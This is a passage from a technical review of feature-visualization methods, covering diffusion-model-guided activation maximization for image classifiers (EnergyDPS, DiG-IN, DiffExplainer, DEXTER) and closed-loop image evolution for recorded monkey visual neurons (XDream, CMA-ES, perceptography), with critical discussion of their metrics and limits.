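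Guidance needs a single number, so they added 0.3 times the largest entry of the map to 0.7 times the average of its positive part. They report that this was more stable than using the largest entry alone and reduced repetitive textures. However, this score favors images that show the feature in many places. A feature with an activation of 20 at one position and zero elsewhere scores about 6, while the same activation at every position scores 20. Several copies of a pattern in the final picture may therefore result from how the score is calculated rather than from what activates the feature most.

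Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with two other methods. MACO, which Fel and colleagues developed, uses no generator. DiffExplainer adjusts the text input of Stable Diffusion, which Zhou and colleagues argue cannot express many visual features. They tuned each method to reach roughly the activation of the top four ImageNet photographs, so that no method could produce attractive pictures by ignoring the feature. The averages below are for 100 randomly selected features with high activations.

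| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.4228 | 4.4869 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.3259 | 6.7460 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.5791 | 6.7821 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM both estimate how good an image looks without comparing it with an original, and higher scores are better. QualiCLIP uses a model that relates images to text, while NRQM was designed to judge artificially enlarged photographs. EnergyDPS clearly leads on QualiCLIP, but its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is only 0.04, which is too small to mean much without a margin of error. The ranking was the same in an early layer. In a late layer, EnergyDPS and MACO nearly tied on QualiCLIP, at 0.4283 and 0.4274.

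The comparison with MACO needs some caution because Zhou and colleagues' baseline may differ from the original method. They expand the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe a search over pixels that has to withstand simple transformations, whereas in the title of Fel and colleagues' paper it stands for "magnitude constrained optimization".

The two quality scores support the claim that EnergyDPS produces better-looking images at a similar activation. They can't show that those images explain the features better, because neither score takes the feature into account, and a sharp photograph of anything would score well. For example, DiffExplainer's NRQM score nearly equals that of EnergyDPS, but Zhou and colleagues observe that DiffExplainer's pictures often show something different from the photographs that activate the feature most. They also had people rate the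 images without knowing which method had made them, and these ratings come closer to measuring interpretability.

### Too little guidance and too much

With weak guidance, the diffusion model mostly generates what it would have generated without guidance. Too large a prior weight in PPGN has the same effect. Across 2,000 unguided samples, one feature whose images suggest a heart shape had a mean activation of about 0.001.

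Zhou and colleagues then raised the guidance strength in three stages and measured how far the samples moved from the unguided ones, using the kernel inception distance (KID), a relative of the Fréchet inception distance.

| Samples | Mean activation | KID from unguided images |
|---|---|---|
| A second unguided set | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Weak guidance | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium guidance | 10.28 | 49.47 |
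| Strong guidance | 16.17 | 64.66 |

Some of this movement is intended, because a set of images that all show hearts must differ from a random set, even if each one looks like a real photograph. But artifacts would also raise the distance, and the measurement can't be used to separate their effect from the intended one. Comparing the guided images with real photographs that activate the unit equally would be more informative.

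To avoid pushing the activation too high, Zhou and colleagues switch the gradient off whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap. This is sensible in practice, but it changes the target by replacing a(x) with the smaller of a(x) and the cap. The sampler therefore no longer favours images that activate the unit very strongly over those that just reach the cap, so the very strong examples that distinguish tilting from truncation become rarer.

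EnergyDPS also departs from Dhariwal and Nichol's derivation by taking its step sizes from DPS. In the derivation, the variance Σ of each step determines how far the gradient moves the image. With the DPS step sizes, the β that a user sets may differ from the β of the tilted distribution that the samples come closest to. The achieved activation is therefore a more reliable measure of guidance strength than the β setting.

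Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. They also found that image quality fell when they used a diffusion model trained only on faces.

The gradient in line 6 makes the method slow and memory-intensive, because every step needs a backward pass through the large denoising network as well as the network under study. On one H100 graphics processor, generating an image took 96 seconds and 14.6 GB of memory, compared with 48 seconds and 7.8 GB for MACO and 217 seconds and 26.5 GB for DiffExplainer. Searching all of ImageNet for the photographs that most activate a feature took 4,252 seconds, but a single pass through the collection could record the activations of every feature at once. Starting with real photographs may therefore take less computation for someone who wants to examine thousands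 of features.

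## Optimizing the starting noise and the text input of a diffusion model

Guidance changes the denoising steps. An investigator can instead leave those steps alone and change only the diffusion model's starting noise and text prompt. The search then has the same form as DGN-AM, with a full sampling run in place of the generator and the run's inputs in place of the code.

### A sampling run as one function

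This is simplest with a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way. In DiG-IN, Augustin and colleagues use such a sampler, called DDIM, with Stable Diffusion. At each step DDIM mixes the predicted clean image x̂_0 and the estimated noise ε̂ in the proportions of the next, slightly less noisy time-step:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂

Here x is a compressed image, and a decoder turns the final version, x_0, into pixels. The denoising steps add no randomness, so the starting noise x_T and the text completely determine the picture.

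The text enters twice. CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with their captions, encodes the prompt as a list of vectors C. It also encodes an empty prompt, which gives the "null text" ∅. At every step the denoising network estimates the noise once with each encoding, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, C) + w · (ε(x_t, C) − ε(x_t, ∅))

A larger w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, and Augustin and colleagues set it to 3. They also give every time-step its own copies, C_t and ∅_t. The copies of each start out equal, but the search can change them separately. Since the early steps mostly settle the layout of a picture, the text that shapes the layout can come to differ from the text that shapes the details. The whole problem is

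maximize a(image(x_T, C_1, …, C_T, ∅_1, …, ∅_T)) over all of these inputs

Each round of the search runs the sampler from noise to picture and computes the unit's activation. Backpropagation then computes gradients through the unit's network, the decoder and every denoising step, and an optimizer updates all the inputs. DDIM needs at least 20 steps for good pictures, and the intermediate results of so many passes through a large network don't fit in a graphics card's memory. DiG-IN therefore uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of these results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This takes extra computation, but the gradient is still exact. Augustin and colleagues ran only 15 or 20 rounds in the tasks for which they list their settings.

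Stable Diffusion represents a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, so with 20 steps DiG-IN's text inputs alone hold about 2.4 million numbers, roughly three times as many as the pixel values in a 512 × 512 colour image. Its realism therefore doesn't come from optimizing a small code. The denoising network must be what prevents static, and making few changes to a sensible start probably helps too. Augustin and colleagues found the diffusion model to be a strong prior against static, but as a safeguard they also cut 16 random crops from each picture, add a little noise to each and average the loss over the crops. Without this averaging, the gradient of a bird classifier's output was very noisy and did not concentrate on the bird.

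### Four units that respond to water

The search needs a starting prompt, but nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit responds to, so Augustin and colleagues choose the prompt automatically. They take the five training photographs that activate the unit most and use CogAgent, a model that answers questions about pictures, to list the important objects in them. For each object, Stable Diffusion generates eight pictures from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the object's name. The prompt whose pictures activate the unit most on average becomes the starting prompt.

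Augustin and colleagues applied this to the last hidden layer of an SE-ResNet, a 152-layer ImageNet classifier. Four of its units all responded to water, but the optimized pictures showed a different kind of water for each. Each unit responded strongly to its own pictures but not to those for the other three. For the units they examined more closely, pictures generated from the word "water" alone produced much lower activations than the best training photographs, while the optimized pictures produced higher ones. They found similar families elsewhere in the layer. One unit responded more strongly to piles of reddish sand and another to larger chunks, while different "leaf" units responded more strongly to yellow leaves on the ground, withered leaves or green leaves in bushes.

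The comparison across units is more convincing than any single picture. Anything Stable Diffusion adds to every picture of water appears in the pictures for all four units, so it can't alone explain why only one set of pictures excites a given unit. The comparison doesn't show which part of the picture matters, since the pictures may differ in colour, surface and surroundings at the same time.

### How far the starting prompt fixes the answer

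At least two of the water units started from the same word and ended with different pictures, so the prompt didn't determine the details. Another experiment supports this. Augustin and colleagues altered pictures of an ImageNet class generated by Stable Diffusion to raise the confidence of an adversarially robust classifier and lower that of an ordinary one. The objects kept their shapes but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. When the classifiers' roles were swapped, the same pictures gained richer textures and their shapes changed. Both runs used the same generator and starting pictures, so the difference must come from the classifiers.

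The subject of the picture is harder to change than its details. The objective has many local maxima, and Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point directly influences the result. This influence can be strong. In one failed case, they tried to change a photograph so that a classifier would label it a clumber, a breed of spaniel, but Stable Diffusion did not associate the word with a dog and generated a person. The optimization recovered the photograph's background but never produced the dog.

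The starting procedure also favours some answers over others. CogAgent lists objects, so a search for a unit that responds to a colour contrast will start from whatever object the unit's top photographs contain. If a unit responds to two unrelated things, the search starts from the one whose pictures score higher. Augustin and colleagues say they aim to show one concept per unit, not a complete list. Repeating the search from the lower-ranked objects and from an unrelated prompt would be a simple check. If a search that began with "rock" also ended in the same kind of water, that would be much better evidence that the unit responds to that water.

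In their appendix, Augustin and colleagues add that the method inherits Stable Diffusion's faults. The pictures for one unit have the malformed hands and feet typical of that model. If Stable Diffusion has never learned a concept, the search may also miss images that would expose a weakness of the classifier. They did not see this in their tests, though it would be hard to notice. The method also needs much more computation than generating a picture from a prompt, and they suggest using faster diffusion models that need one to eight steps.

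### Searching over the prompt alone

When the search changes the starting noise, its result is a single picture. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, change only the text, and look for a prompt that activates the unit whatever the noise:

maximize the average over noise x_T of a(image(x_T, v)) over prompt vectors v

The vector v replaces a word in the prompt before CLIP's text encoder processes it. In the smallest version, v is the whole prompt. The method draws new noise each round, because a prompt optimized for one fixed noise overfits to it and no longer produces varied pictures. Li and colleagues treated BigGAN's class vector in much the same way. To keep the backward pass short, the method uses a latent consistency model, a diffusion model adapted to finish in fewer than ten steps. An investigator can also fix part of the text, for example by starting the prompt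 with "the shape of" to search for shapes that excite the unit.

The pictures for the "padlock" output of a robust ResNet-50 showed a wood pattern and no padlock. If such pictures strongly activate the output, the output does not require a padlock.

Pennisi and colleagues turned this into an automatic check. For each class, they take the five most important features in the classifier's last hidden layer and generate ten pictures for each feature. The method then uses a segmentation system to find the class object, and labels the feature "spurious" if the object covers too little of the pictures. A hidden feature usually contributes to several classes, so its pictures might show an object from another class. To avoid this, the search maximizes the class output together with the feature, so the pictures don't show exactly what the feature responds to by itself.

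### DEXTER's readable prompts

The vector v need not correspond to any word, so nobody can read the optimized prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. It starts from a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___", and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to complete it. BERT would normally fill in the most likely words, so *DEXTER* puts a trainable vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence to influence BERT's output. The search changes only this vector.

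1. BERT gives each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary a score for every blank.
2. A Gumbel-softmax picks one word per blank. It adds random noise to the scores and takes the highest, in a way that still lets a gradient through.
3. A fixed table translates the words into CLIP's vocabulary. Words without a counterpart become zeros, which teaches the search to avoid them.
4. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the sentence in four steps, and the classifier processes it.
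5. Backpropagation carries the gradient through all of these networks to the trainable vector.

The loss for this search is

L = Σ_k ℓ(n_k) − Σ_i log s_i(y_i)

In the first sum, n_k is the activation of the k-th chosen unit, and ℓ is −n_k for a hidden unit and −log n_k for a class probability. The second sum was needed because the gradient reaching the vector was too small. For each blank i, the method stores the word y_i that has produced the best activation so far, averaged over all the times the word came up. The term s_i(y_i) is the probability BERT gives to that word, so the loss favors choosing it again.

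This second sum accounts for most of the search's success. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many activated the intended class. With several blanks, the average was 11.8 without the second sum and 75.4 with it. The search thus seems to succeed more by trying words and repeating those that worked than by following the unit's gradient.

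The 30 classes came from SalientImageNet, in which annotators had labelled the most important features of each class as core or spurious. Half of the classes had only core features and half had only spurious ones.

| Prompt | Core classes | Spurious classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| Captions derived from DiffExplainer | 47.7 | 33.2 |
| DEXTER | 87.9 | 63.0 |

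For the core classes, DEXTER was hardly better than the class name alone. It had a clearer advantage for classes that depend on something other than the object, but the results varied so much that 15 classes give only a rough estimate of that advantage. The comparison also puts DiffExplainer at a disadvantage by replacing the vectors it optimizes with captions.

The case for readable prompts is clearest with Waterbirds, a data set in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER found words for the background rather than the bird: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. Carnemolla and colleagues then used these words to sort the photographs into groups and retrained the classifier to do well on every group. This raised its accuracy on the worst group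 from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5%, but lowered its average accuracy from 97.3% to 92.0%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the same procedure raised the worst-group accuracy for recognizing blond hair from 47.7% to 91.3%. Finding the words required no photographs, but the sorting and retraining did.

DEXTER can also write a report on whether a classifier is biased. It generates 50 pictures for a class, a version of ChatGPT captions them, and a second copy summarizes the captions and judges the classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using photographs from the FairFaces collection. In one training set, men were overrepresented among the younger people and women among the older. Human raters gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5. The reports also closely resembled those written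 from the training photographs, with an average text similarity of 0.90.

These scores are encouraging, but fluent text can score well without being accurate. The report on the biased classifier's younger class mentions men only as a "slight focus", after two other supposed biases that the experiment had not introduced, in skin tone and in idealized facial features. Both may have come from Stable Diffusion or the language model. Carnemolla and colleagues tested for invented content by adding the most prominent visual cue from each report to the image prompt. The classifier's activation rose, which supports that cue but not the rest of each report.

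The search takes about ten minutes per class on three H100 GPUs, and producing the 100 pictures and the report then takes about 15 seconds.

### What a prompt cannot reach

Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can produce only some distributions of images. Their argument compares these with q_β, the tilted version of the natural distribution p. If q is a distribution that some prompt produces, and it reaches the required mean activation, then

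KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

The last term is the extra divergence that comes from working through text. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the natural distribution was N(0, 1) and the tilted one was N(2, 1), at a divergence of 2 nats. Suppose a prompt could produce only normally distributed numbers with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their divergence from N(0, 1) would be 2.32 nats, and the extra 0.32 equals their divergence from N(2, 1).

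The inequality holds for any limited set of distributions, but it doesn't show how large the last term is for real prompts. Zhou and colleagues expect that term to be large for hidden features that are too fine-grained for words or that mix several concepts. This expectation fits DEXTER better than DiffExplainer, whose vectors can take values that no word has. Those vectors still have to pass through a text encoder, but we don't know how much that excludes.

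Their experiments on DINOv3 features suggest that a prompt can activate a hidden feature, but it is less clear whether the resulting pictures help anyone understand that feature. For a feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns, DiffExplainer's pictures reached an activation of 16.5, slightly above the 15.8 of EnergyDPS, but scored only 0.40 on the image-quality measure QualiCLIP, compared with 0.73 for EnergyDPS.

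A user study by Carnemolla and colleagues gives some evidence that words lose visual detail. They asked 100 people to compare pictures generated for hidden features with maps of the regions a classifier had used in real photographs. People preferred the pictures from DEXTER, which uses real words, for matching meaning and context. They preferred those from DiffExplainer, which uses free vectors, for matching shape, texture and colour.

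Zhou and colleagues also warn of what they call object drift, in which an added objective replaces the thing under study. To demonstrate it, they guided EnergyDPS with a feature's activation and with a CLIP score for how well the picture matches a fixed text. They then compared four pictures:

| Measure | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | 16.80 | 16.67 | 17.74 | 16.07 |
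| CLIP score for the text | 4.21 | 10.14 | 31.34 | 40.80 |

The CLIP score rose almost tenfold and the content of the pictures changed greatly, while the activation barely changed. Someone who saw only the last picture might think the feature responds to content that came from the text. This is a fair criticism of DiffExplainer's check for spurious features, which adds a class output to the objective. It applies less to the basic DiffExplainer search or to DEXTER, since neither rewards agreement with a given text. The four pictures also activate the feature about equally, so much of what differs between them evidently has little effect on its activation.

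The best defense of text-based methods is that their results are easy to check. "Fence" and "harbor" are short, definite guesses about a classifier, and anyone can test them on photographs. Zhou and colleagues concede that text loses less when the unit is a class output, because class labels usually correspond to words. DEXTER's strongest results are also for class outputs. For hidden units, a prompt is more useful as a first guess than as a full description.

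### Features inside the diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski's method, latent visualization by optimization, uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the prior for visualizing that model's own features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which is closely related to the transcoder in the DINOv3 experiments.

A feature may play different roles early and late in denoising, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski count how often it is among the 20 most active features at each time-step across a data set, and visualize it separately at up to three peaks in this count. To get a starting image, they generate a picture while adding the feature's direction to the layer's activations (steering). They then compress this picture and adjust the compressed version over 100 steps to raise the feature's activation at the chosen time-step. Penalties keep the compressed version's values in the range that the decoder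 normally receives, because values outside it give oversaturated pictures. They run the decoder only at the end, since backpropagating through it would make the search about ten times slower.

Once the diffusion model has generated the starting image, it serves only to measure the feature, while the search changes the compressed image directly. This helps explain why the search collapsed into noise without a plausible starting image.

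For one feature, the method produced delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at every peak. The activation reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation. The data-set pictures that most activated the feature shared a composition along the same diagonal, but no object or texture. A search that starts from a list of objects, like DiG-IN's, might never have suggested the diagonal, and it would not have been obvious from the data-set pictures alone because their content varied so much.

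Using one network for both roles avoids the mismatch that arose in DGN-AM when its CaffeNet-based generator was used to visualize ResNet-50. But it makes the evidence less independent. Steering shows what the model generates when a feature is strong, while optimization searches for inputs that strengthen the feature. The resulting images can differ, as they did for the diagonal feature, where steering gave a more uniform grey-beige pattern. When they agree, it may only be because the search stayed near its starting image.

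This happened with a second feature. At two of its three peaks, the optimized images clearly contained a human figure, as did the data-set examples. At the third, the optimized images were plain and resembled the starting image, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the strongest peak. Readers can recognize this failure from the low activation, but such cases would be easier to recognize if every visualization appeared next to its starting image, with the activations of both.

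The penalties can also change what a feature appears to respond to. One feature first produced a muddy texture, which became a clean, cable-like structure only when Szokalski and Modrzejewski strengthened the random shifts and a penalty on the compressed image's mean and variance. The cables matched the data-set examples, so the change was probably an improvement. But Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose such settings by eye, on the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 features, so anyone applying them to a new feature needs to check the result against data-set examples.

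## Closed-loop image synthesis for recorded neurons

Backpropagation requires every weight between the image and the unit to compute a gradient, and nobody knows these weights for a brain. When the unit is a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex, an investigator can only show an image, count the electrical pulses (spikes) the neuron fires, and use the count to choose the next image. Neuroscientists call this a closed loop.

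In principle, the investigator could estimate the gradient by raising one entry of the code at a time and recording the change in firing rate. With DeePSim's 4,096-entry codes, a single step would take more than 4,000 images. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, put the usual budget at 1,000 to 3,000 images, shown over 20 to 40 minutes, so the recording would end before the first step was complete.

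A neuron's response also varies between presentations of the same image. In a common model, the spike count is a Poisson variable, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If an image evokes 20 spikes on average, the standard deviation is about 4.5 spikes, or 22% of the mean. Noise this large would hide the effect of a small change to one entry, and halving it by averaging takes four presentations of every image.

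### One cycle of XDream

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, avoided gradients by combining DeePSim's fc6 generator with a genetic algorithm, a kind of search that needs only a score for each candidate. Charles Connor and colleagues had already used genetic algorithms on visual neurons, but with shapes described by a fixed set of parameters. The new method, XDream, searches among the generator's images instead. One cycle, or generation, works as follows:

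1. The cycle starts with 40 codes. In the first generation, these produce blurred grey textures.
2. The generator turns each code into a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels.
3. The monkey looks at a fixed point while the screen shows each image for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The image covers the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field in which the neuron responds. Forty reference images, such as faces, places and line drawings, appear among the synthetic ones. The monkey earns a drop of water or juice for holding its gaze through a few images.
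4. The score of each image is the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appears, minus the rate in the first 60 milliseconds, when the response has not yet begun.
5. The ten codes with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next generation.
6. Thirty new codes come from pairs of parents. Codes with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and each new code takes 75% from one parent and 25% from the other.
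7. Every entry of a new code has a one-in-four chance of a random change, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.75. About 1,000 of the 4,096 entries therefore change.

The ten old codes and the thirty new ones start the next cycle. A run lasts up to 250 generations and takes one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey keeps fixating.

Showing the ten best images again reduces the effect of noise, because a code that scored well by luck will probably score lower the next time and drop out of the top ten. Codes with low scores can still become parents, so one unlucky response does not necessarily eliminate a useful code. Neurons often respond less after many presentations, which could hide the progress of the search, so a fixed set of reference images serves as a control.

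### Evolved images for neurons in IT cortex

Ponce and colleagues ran XDream 46 times in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of six macaque monkeys. IT cortex is a late stage of visual processing, where many neurons respond to complex objects such as faces. Some electrodes recorded a single neuron and others a small group. The response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of the 46 runs. The average increase per animal ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second, while the average change in response to the reference images ranged from −11 to +9.

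The comparison with natural images is less one-sided. The strongest responses to synthetic and reference images differed significantly in 25 of 46 runs, and the synthetic image produced the stronger response in 24 of those. The reference sets held at most 2,550 pictures, so there may well be a photograph that excites the neuron more than any evolved image. At one of the few sites where a photograph did better, the best pictures showed an animal-care worker in a mask and gown who visited the monkeys every day. The synthetic images for that site somewhat resembled this person.

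None of the evolved images would pass for a photograph, and some show no identifiable object. For one neuron in posterior IT, runs on three different days all produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown shape with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, this neuron responded most to those of monkeys, and five of the top ten showed a monkey's head and torso. Runs at another site repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background, which may correspond to a single eye. In a monkey whose electrodes lay in a region that responds to places, runs at one site produced straight-edged shapes.

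Some of the content in these images has little to do with the neuron. The sites responded mainly to the side of the visual field opposite the electrodes, so Ponce and colleagues advise readers to cover the other half of some pictures. The generator also produced a patch at the centre right of some images. The same patch appeared in simulated runs, which showed that it was a fault of the generator. It was easy to spot because it had the same place and shape for unrelated units, but a subtler artifact could go unnoticed.

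Neurons in primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges of particular orientations, so XDream's results there can be checked against preferences measured by another method. In a seventh monkey, Ponce and colleagues measured the preferred orientations of four V1 sites with striped patterns and ran XDream six times. The orientations in the part of the evolved image within the receptive field correlated with the measured preferences at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. Orientation is a simple property, however, and most IT neurons have no comparable independent measurement.

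### Predicting responses to new pictures

If an evolved image captures what a neuron responds to, photographs similar to it should excite the neuron more than dissimilar ones. Ponce and colleagues tested this in three monkeys. To measure similarity, they correlated the evolved image's activations in AlexNet's fc6 layer with those of at least 60,000 photographs. They selected the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar, and showed all 30 to the same neuron in the same session.

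The evolved images evoked the strongest responses, followed by the most similar photographs, with the middle and least similar groups lowest. The median drop from one group to the next was between 5.7 and 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. The evolved image therefore predicts responses to pictures that played no part in the search. But the test is coarse. For one neuron, the most similar photographs were of cats, dogs and monkeys, while the least similar were of places and objects with long straight edges. That comparison can't distinguish a neuron that responds to any round shape with dark spots from one that needs a whole animal.

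They also found that changing an image's position, size or rotation disturbed a neuron's ranking of three evolved images more than its ranking of three photographs. They suggest that neurons tolerate such changes less when the image is close to their optimum. The choice of images could also explain this. The photographs came from the near, middle and far groups, so the responses to them differed widely. The evolved images all came from the final generation, so the responses to them were probably similar, and small changes could easily reorder them.

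### Testing the search on network units

Neural recordings are too short and too variable to compare many search settings. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) therefore replaced the neuron with units of artificial networks, using only the units' activations and not their gradients. Each run used 10,000 images, and they compared the best image from the last generation with all 1.4 million photographs in their ImageNet collection.

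For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, XDream reached an activation of 72.42, compared with 30.67 for the best of 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 for the best photograph in the whole collection. XDream's images also beat the best photograph for most units in six networks trained on ImageNet and one trained on places. The main exceptions were in the early layers of two Inception networks. The goldfish example also shows that a small set of photographs can miss ones that produce much higher activations, which matters for the monkey experiments because they used 2,550 pictures.

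To imitate neurons, Xiao and Kreiman drew each response from a Poisson distribution and scaled the activations so that a good image gave about 20 spikes. Performance fell, but XDream still found better images than random sampling did for four of the five layers tested, all except CaffeNet's output layer. Even when a good image gave only five spikes, XDream found better images than any ImageNet photograph for about half of the units in those four layers.

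They also varied the other parts of the method.

Ten different sets of random starting codes led to final activations that varied by less than 10%, though the resulting pictures differed in detail. When Xiao and Kreiman blended the codes of two such pictures, the blend activated units in the fully connected layers less than either original did, so the two may lie on separate peaks. In the higher layers, it helped to start from the 20 photographs that most activated a unit, though how much depended on how the photographs were converted into codes. It made little difference in an early layer. For deep units, a random start therefore probably keeps the search from reaching the best image the generator can produce. But an experimenter would rarely know such good photographs in advance, and photographs that produced average activation were no better than random codes.

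A DeePSim generator trained on places worked about as well as the one trained on ImageNet. An earlier version of the study, *Gradient-free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), found that generators inverting CaffeNet's fourth convolutional layer or a higher one reached similar activations, though the output layer's generator did somewhat worse. Searching over raw pixels worked poorly except for units in the second layer. In DGN-AM, fc6 codes gave clearly better-looking pictures, so their advantage seems to be larger for coherence than for activation.

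One alternative to the genetic algorithm for optimizing the image code estimates a slope from small changes to the code. Another, natural evolution strategies, repeatedly shifts a distribution of codes towards higher scores. Without noise, both did better than the genetic algorithm in the fully connected layers and worse in the convolutional ones. With noise, the genetic algorithm was at least as good as either in every layer tested, and the slope method often failed completely. Results on noiseless units are therefore a poor guide to which optimizer will work on real neurons.

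### CMA-ES

Wang and Ponce later found an optimizer that did better on neurons too. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, draws each generation of codes from a Gaussian cloud with centre m, width σ and a shape given by a covariance matrix C:

z_i = m + σ n_i, with n_i drawn from N(0, C)

It ranks these codes by the responses to their images and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones:

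m ← w_1 z_(1) + w_2 z_(2) + …

Here z_(1) is the code with the highest response, and the weights decrease with rank and sum to 1. The algorithm then adjusts σ according to how far the centre has moved over the last few generations, and updates C to stretch the cloud in directions that have led to higher responses.

With 3,000 images per run on AlexNet units, CMA-ES reached 167% of the genetic algorithm's activation on average. It reached 196% without noise and 146% when the noise was half as large as the response. In two monkeys, Wang and Ponce ran both algorithms on the same sites in V1, V4 (an intermediate visual area) and IT. In the 12 of 14 experiments where at least one algorithm raised the firing rate, CMA-ES ended 44% higher than the genetic algorithm. They compared the two after equal numbers of generations, so this result doesn't measure how many images CMA-ES saves. But since CMA-ES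 ended this much higher, it presumably passed the genetic algorithm's final level earlier.

Surprisingly, CMA-ES succeeded with hardly any of the covariance adaptation it is named for. For 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix C contains about 8.4 million separate numbers, far more than 3,000 noisy responses could determine, and the algorithm's default settings update it extremely slowly in so many dimensions. In simulated runs of the variant used on the monkeys, the largest final variance was only 1.0002 times the smallest, so the cloud of samples was still practically a sphere.

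Wang and Ponce attribute much of the gain to steps that turn the code less as the search proceeds. Lengthening a DeePSim code mainly raises the image's contrast, while turning it changes the pattern. Codes grow longer during a run, so a step of fixed length turns them less and less. A perpendicular step of length 50 turns a code of length 100 by 27°, but a code of length 300 by only 9°. In the simulations, the average angle between codes of the same generation fell from 90° to 29° as the search moved from trying very different patterns to refining one of them.

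This growth is typical of a random walk, so an increase in image contrast is not good evidence that a neuron prefers high contrast. High-contrast images also tend to excite visual neurons more, so some of the algorithm's advantage may come from contrast rather than from a better pattern.

Wang and Ponce tested their explanation by building SphereCMA, which keeps all codes at the same length, never updates the covariance matrix C, and shrinks the angular step size on a fixed schedule. It beat every version of CMA-ES on the network units without noise, but was no better with noise. The shrinking angle therefore explains only part of the success, and Wang and Ponce leave open what makes CMA-ES resistant to noise.

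The searches also moved further along the directions of the code that change the image most. In 264 runs on monkey neurons, the distance moved along a direction had a correlation of 0.32 with the logarithm of its eigenvalue. The correlation was about 0.2 in control searches driven by random scores, so much of this tendency would appear whatever the neuron responded to.

### Bell-shaped tuning around an evolved image

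An evolved image can also serve as a landmark for measuring how a neuron's response changes nearby. Neuroscientists usually measure tuning along one property at a time, such as the orientation of a bar. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, treat such a curve as one slice through a landscape that assigns a firing rate to every image in the generator's space. Starting from an evolved peak, they varied the image along two-dimensional surfaces in DeePSim's code space and recorded the responses. The firing rate fell off smoothly in the shape of a bell, much like a radial basis function, which depends only on the distance d from a centre. A simple example is

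r(d) = A exp(−d²/2w²)

where A is the height of the peak and w its width. The response is 61% of the maximum at a distance of w and 14% at 2w.

Earlier studies of face neurons had instead reported ramps, in which the response keeps rising as a facial feature becomes more extreme. A bell can look like a ramp if the test images cover only one side of it. In the formula above, a series of faces running from 2w to 0.5w would raise the response steadily from 14% to 88% of the maximum.

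Any smooth function falls away from its maximum, so a hill close to the evolved image is expected. It is more informative that the hill shape held over a very wide range of image changes and differed systematically between areas. Wang (2023), in *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, reports that from V1 through V4 to posterior IT the peaks became sharper, involved more dimensions of the code and took more generations to find. With a fixed number of images, a search in IT is therefore more likely to stop below the peak than one in V1, as Xiao and Kreiman's results for deep network units would also suggest.

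*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) proposes that units in the higher layers of artificial networks behave like bell-shaped radial basis functions near a peak, but not across the whole image space. If neurons do the same, distance from a single evolved image will predict responses well only for images near it.

### What stimulating the neurons does to perception

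The image that makes a neuron fire most is not necessarily what the animal sees when the neuron fires. For example, some cone cells in the retina respond mainly to green light, but stimulating one may not make a person see green, because the colour also depends on the activity of other cones. Perceptography uses a generator to search for images that match the effect of stimulating IT cortex.

The experimenters made neurons in the IT cortex of two monkeys sensitive to light and placed small lamps on its surface. The monkeys looked at a BigGAN image that changed for 150 milliseconds and then changed back. In half the trials, a lamp activated about a cubic millimetre of cortex during the change. The monkeys reported with an eye movement whether they had detected stimulation, and received a reward only for correct answers. An optimizer collected the images that led to false reports of stimulation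 and generated variants of them, until an image led to false reports in at least 60% of its presentations.

The experimenters completed 32 searches at seven cortical sites, and each search took 30,000 to 50,000 trials over about three weeks. Without stimulation, the winning images produced false reports 70% of the time on average, compared with 3 to 6% for images outside the optimization. Choosing winners by their false reports probably inflates the 70% somewhat, but not enough to explain the difference. Repeating a search led to a similar image, and stronger stimulation led to larger changes in the image.

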